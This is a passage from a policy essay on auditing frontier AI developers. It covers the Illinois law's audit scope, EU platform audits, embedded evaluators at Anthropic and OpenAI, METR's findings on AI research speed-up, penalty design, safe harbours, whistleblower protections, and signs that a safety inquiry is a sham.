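The audit covers section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, but the Act's text limits the audit to "this Section". The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor doesn't have to check them.

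More importantly, the auditor doesn't have to judge what a model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason. It adds that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer that promised to run one public list of 500 questions about biological weapons, and ran it, would pass that part of the audit.

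Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Trade groups such as NetChoice opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors, methods or safety standards yet. New York's legislators had passed a similar requirement and then dropped it during negotiations. There is a real shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects that ordinary auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers will lack audit experience or the necessary independence. But the audits don't start until 2028, and few people would train for the work if no law required it.

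### What platform audits have found

The EU's Digital Services Act has required annual audits of the largest platforms and search engines for longer, and it has stricter rules on auditor independence. An auditor can't have sold the company related consulting in the previous year, or have audited it under the Act for more than ten years in a row, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

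The first audit reports, mostly from large accounting firms, came out in late 2024 and found that most platforms fell short on at least one duty. They were less useful for judging how well a platform had assessed its risks. There was no agreed standard for a good assessment, so auditors largely checked whether the company had followed a documented process. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating.

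The Commission's first fine under the Act followed its own investigation. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, running a deficient archive of advertisements, and failing to give researchers effective access to public data. The Commission can judge whether an archive is deficient without much dispute. Whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok is harder to judge, and is part of a later investigation that also covers X's audit duties.

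### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual auditor arrives after the important decisions have been made and sees what the company has kept. Some AI developers have begun letting independent evaluators work inside the company instead. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

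A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms differ most in how much the evaluators can see and what they can publish.

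| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
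| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing learned only from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it | Nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential. If OpenAI won't confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI approves its staff. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

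At OpenAI, METR has more freedom than Transluce to choose what to examine, but only within one large training run. Goodfire is less independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contract for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An evaluator may be honest even if the company it evaluates has tried to buy it, but it would fail most tests of independence.

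*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published the areas it wanted outsiders to assess and asked for time to fix problems before publication. Asking for time to fix problems is reasonable, but letting the company choose what is assessed is riskier, because it knows its weak points and could steer assessors away from them.

Even so, these terms are better than earlier ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Anthropic could have vetoed a review of its August risk report by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. All the current arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to renew them after a bad report, whereas the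 EU's AI Office doesn't need a developer's invitation.

### What METR's access revealed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The size of the speed-up mattered because the company's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

METR also read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

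The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. An auditor checking procedure would have found that Anthropic had published its report, and one checking the arithmetic might have found nothing wrong. Only someone with access to the private version could see that Anthropic was unsure whether the true figure was above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

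Even with its access, METR could not determine how large the speed-up was. Most of the team estimated about twice the earlier pace, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. The team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

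Readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous. A regulator with security clearance could read the full evidence without publishing it, much as Krewski's team examined the private medical records from the Six Cities study.

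### Fines, bans, presumptions and prison

If a company saves *S* by skipping an investigation and has a probability *q* of getting caught, a fine has to exceed *S* ÷ *q* to make skipping it unprofitable. For example, if a study costs $5 million and one in four companies that skip it get caught, the fine would have to be over $20 million. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so skipping that study would save money even if every violation were caught.

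Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than the investigation itself. If a developer has $60 billion in annual revenue and a new model would add 10 per cent, three weeks of testing before release would cost it about $345 million in sales. With a one in four chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $1.38 billion to make skipping the tests unprofitable. The AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.8 billion for this company, is just enough, but regulators seldom impose the maximum.

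If a regulator keeps a product off the market until the company files its investigation, the regulator can easily see when the file is missing, and the company gains nothing by skipping the work. But the company then has a reason to file something superficial and hope that nobody reads it, as happened with many European chemical registrations. Banning a product after release is harder, as the FDA found with Elevidys, because users who depend on it will object.

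Under an **adverse presumption**, a court assumes that a skipped test would have had a bad result, much as Wagner proposed for untested products. The company's costs therefore grow with the number of people hurt, and no inspectors are needed. But as with other lawsuits, this works less well when a harm is slow and widespread or costs more than the company can pay.

**Personal liability** affects managers who would otherwise leave shareholders to pay the fine. If used carelessly, it could lead them to avoid hearing bad news. American accounting law addresses this by requiring chief executives to certify the company's accounts and to certify that they have evaluated the controls behind them. A chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A similar certificate for AI would state that the company had searched for specified dangers and told the regulator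 what it found, so executives could not use ignorance of the search as a defence.

These penalties fit different failures. A regulator can block release when a required test is missing, and impose fines based on revenue when a study due after release is not done. Presumptions help people injured by a harm that the missing test might have revealed. Prison should be for people who lie about an investigation, as the managers at Industrial Bio-Test did, because few competent people would take a safety job if an honest mistake could send them to jail.

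### When penalties discourage looking

Fines can reward ignorance just as lawsuits do. Suppose the law fines a developer $100 million for a serious defect, whoever finds it, and that outsiders would discover only 5 per cent of the defects a developer never looked for. A developer with a defect pays $100 million if it looks and reports, but an average of $5 million if it doesn't look. If the law halved the fine for self-reported defects, the developer would still pay less on average by not looking. The discount would have to be more than 95 per cent, or the law would need a separate, larger penalty for not looking.

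Audits create the same problem. The law firm Cooley warns that reports under the Illinois law may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers secret. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests a trial audit before 2028. A cautious company might combine the two by having its lawyers commission the trial audit to keep the results secret.

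EPA's audit policy waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic review, reports it and fixes it. The company normally has 21 days to report the violation and 60 days to fix it, and it still has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. But the policy excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, so someone drafting a duty to investigate can't simply copy it.

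Under a safe harbour for required research, a developer could avoid a fine for a defect if it reports the danger within a few days of finding it and limits the harm while preparing a repair. It would lose this protection if it hid part of the finding, missed the repair deadline, or had already ignored credible warnings. The safe harbour shouldn't protect developers from compensation claims by people who have been hurt. Developers would therefore still have some reason to fear what their research finds, but blocking those claims would leave victims to bear the losses.

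American pilots who unintentionally break an aviation rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to NASA, which does not enforce the rules. The program does not cover accidents or crimes. AI engineers who make a mistake in a safety test might report it through a similar channel, and a neutral body could look for patterns in reports from different companies.

People outside the company who test its models need protection too. Most developers' terms of service restrict testing that can reveal dangerous flaws, so a tester may lose her account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. A law could require this promise for testers who protect users' data and give the developer time to fix serious flaws before publishing them.

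Illinois protects **whistleblowers** who are employed to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling officials about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. But these protections don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, and they would not clearly cover a researcher whose employer cancelled a study of delusions among chatbot users, because that harm doesn't come from a single catastrophe. A law imposing a duty to investigate should protect anyone who reports that a company cancelled, altered or hid a required study, whatever harm the study was about.

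### How to tell a genuine inquiry from a sham

Honest teams also miss deadlines and change their plans, so a single warning sign below doesn't prove bad faith. Several together are a good reason to demand the raw data and interview the people who did the work.

| Question | Sign of a genuine inquiry | Sign of a sham |
|---|---|---|
| Could the result have changed the decision? | The company wrote down in advance which result would delay or stop release | Managers had already promised a launch date, as American officials had promised to support whaling |
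| Who chose the questions? | Critics and people at risk could add some | The company studied only dangers it expected to rule out |
| Could the test have found the harm? | Investigators first tried it on a model with a known defect | The trial was too short or too small, or used the wrong comparison |
| Did the investigators have the facts? | They saw complaints, earlier results and internal doubts | The company left out the key fact, as when a fryer maker didn't tell its patent lawyer about the copying |
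| Did they look for themselves? | They read transcripts and interviewed staff alone | They relied on managers' answers, like the consultant who asked about gloves without visiting a factory |
| Did anyone search without a target? | Testers had time for open-ended work, and someone followed up odd results | Every test concerned a danger already on the list |
| What happened after a bad result? | The company ran a better study or acted on the result | It cancelled the study, or repeated it and reported only the clean run |
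| Does the report admit gaps? | It lists what nobody could find out, and why | It has no limitations, or the same ones every year |
| Can anyone check it? | A regulator has the full evidence, and readers know what the company removed | The evidence is missing and the evaluator may not say so |
| Could staff disagree? | The file contains objections and replies to them | Objectors lost access, or lawyers told staff not to write things down |
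| What changed afterwards? | The company made a repair or delayed release, or explained why it did neither | The conclusion stayed the same after the reasons for it collapsed |
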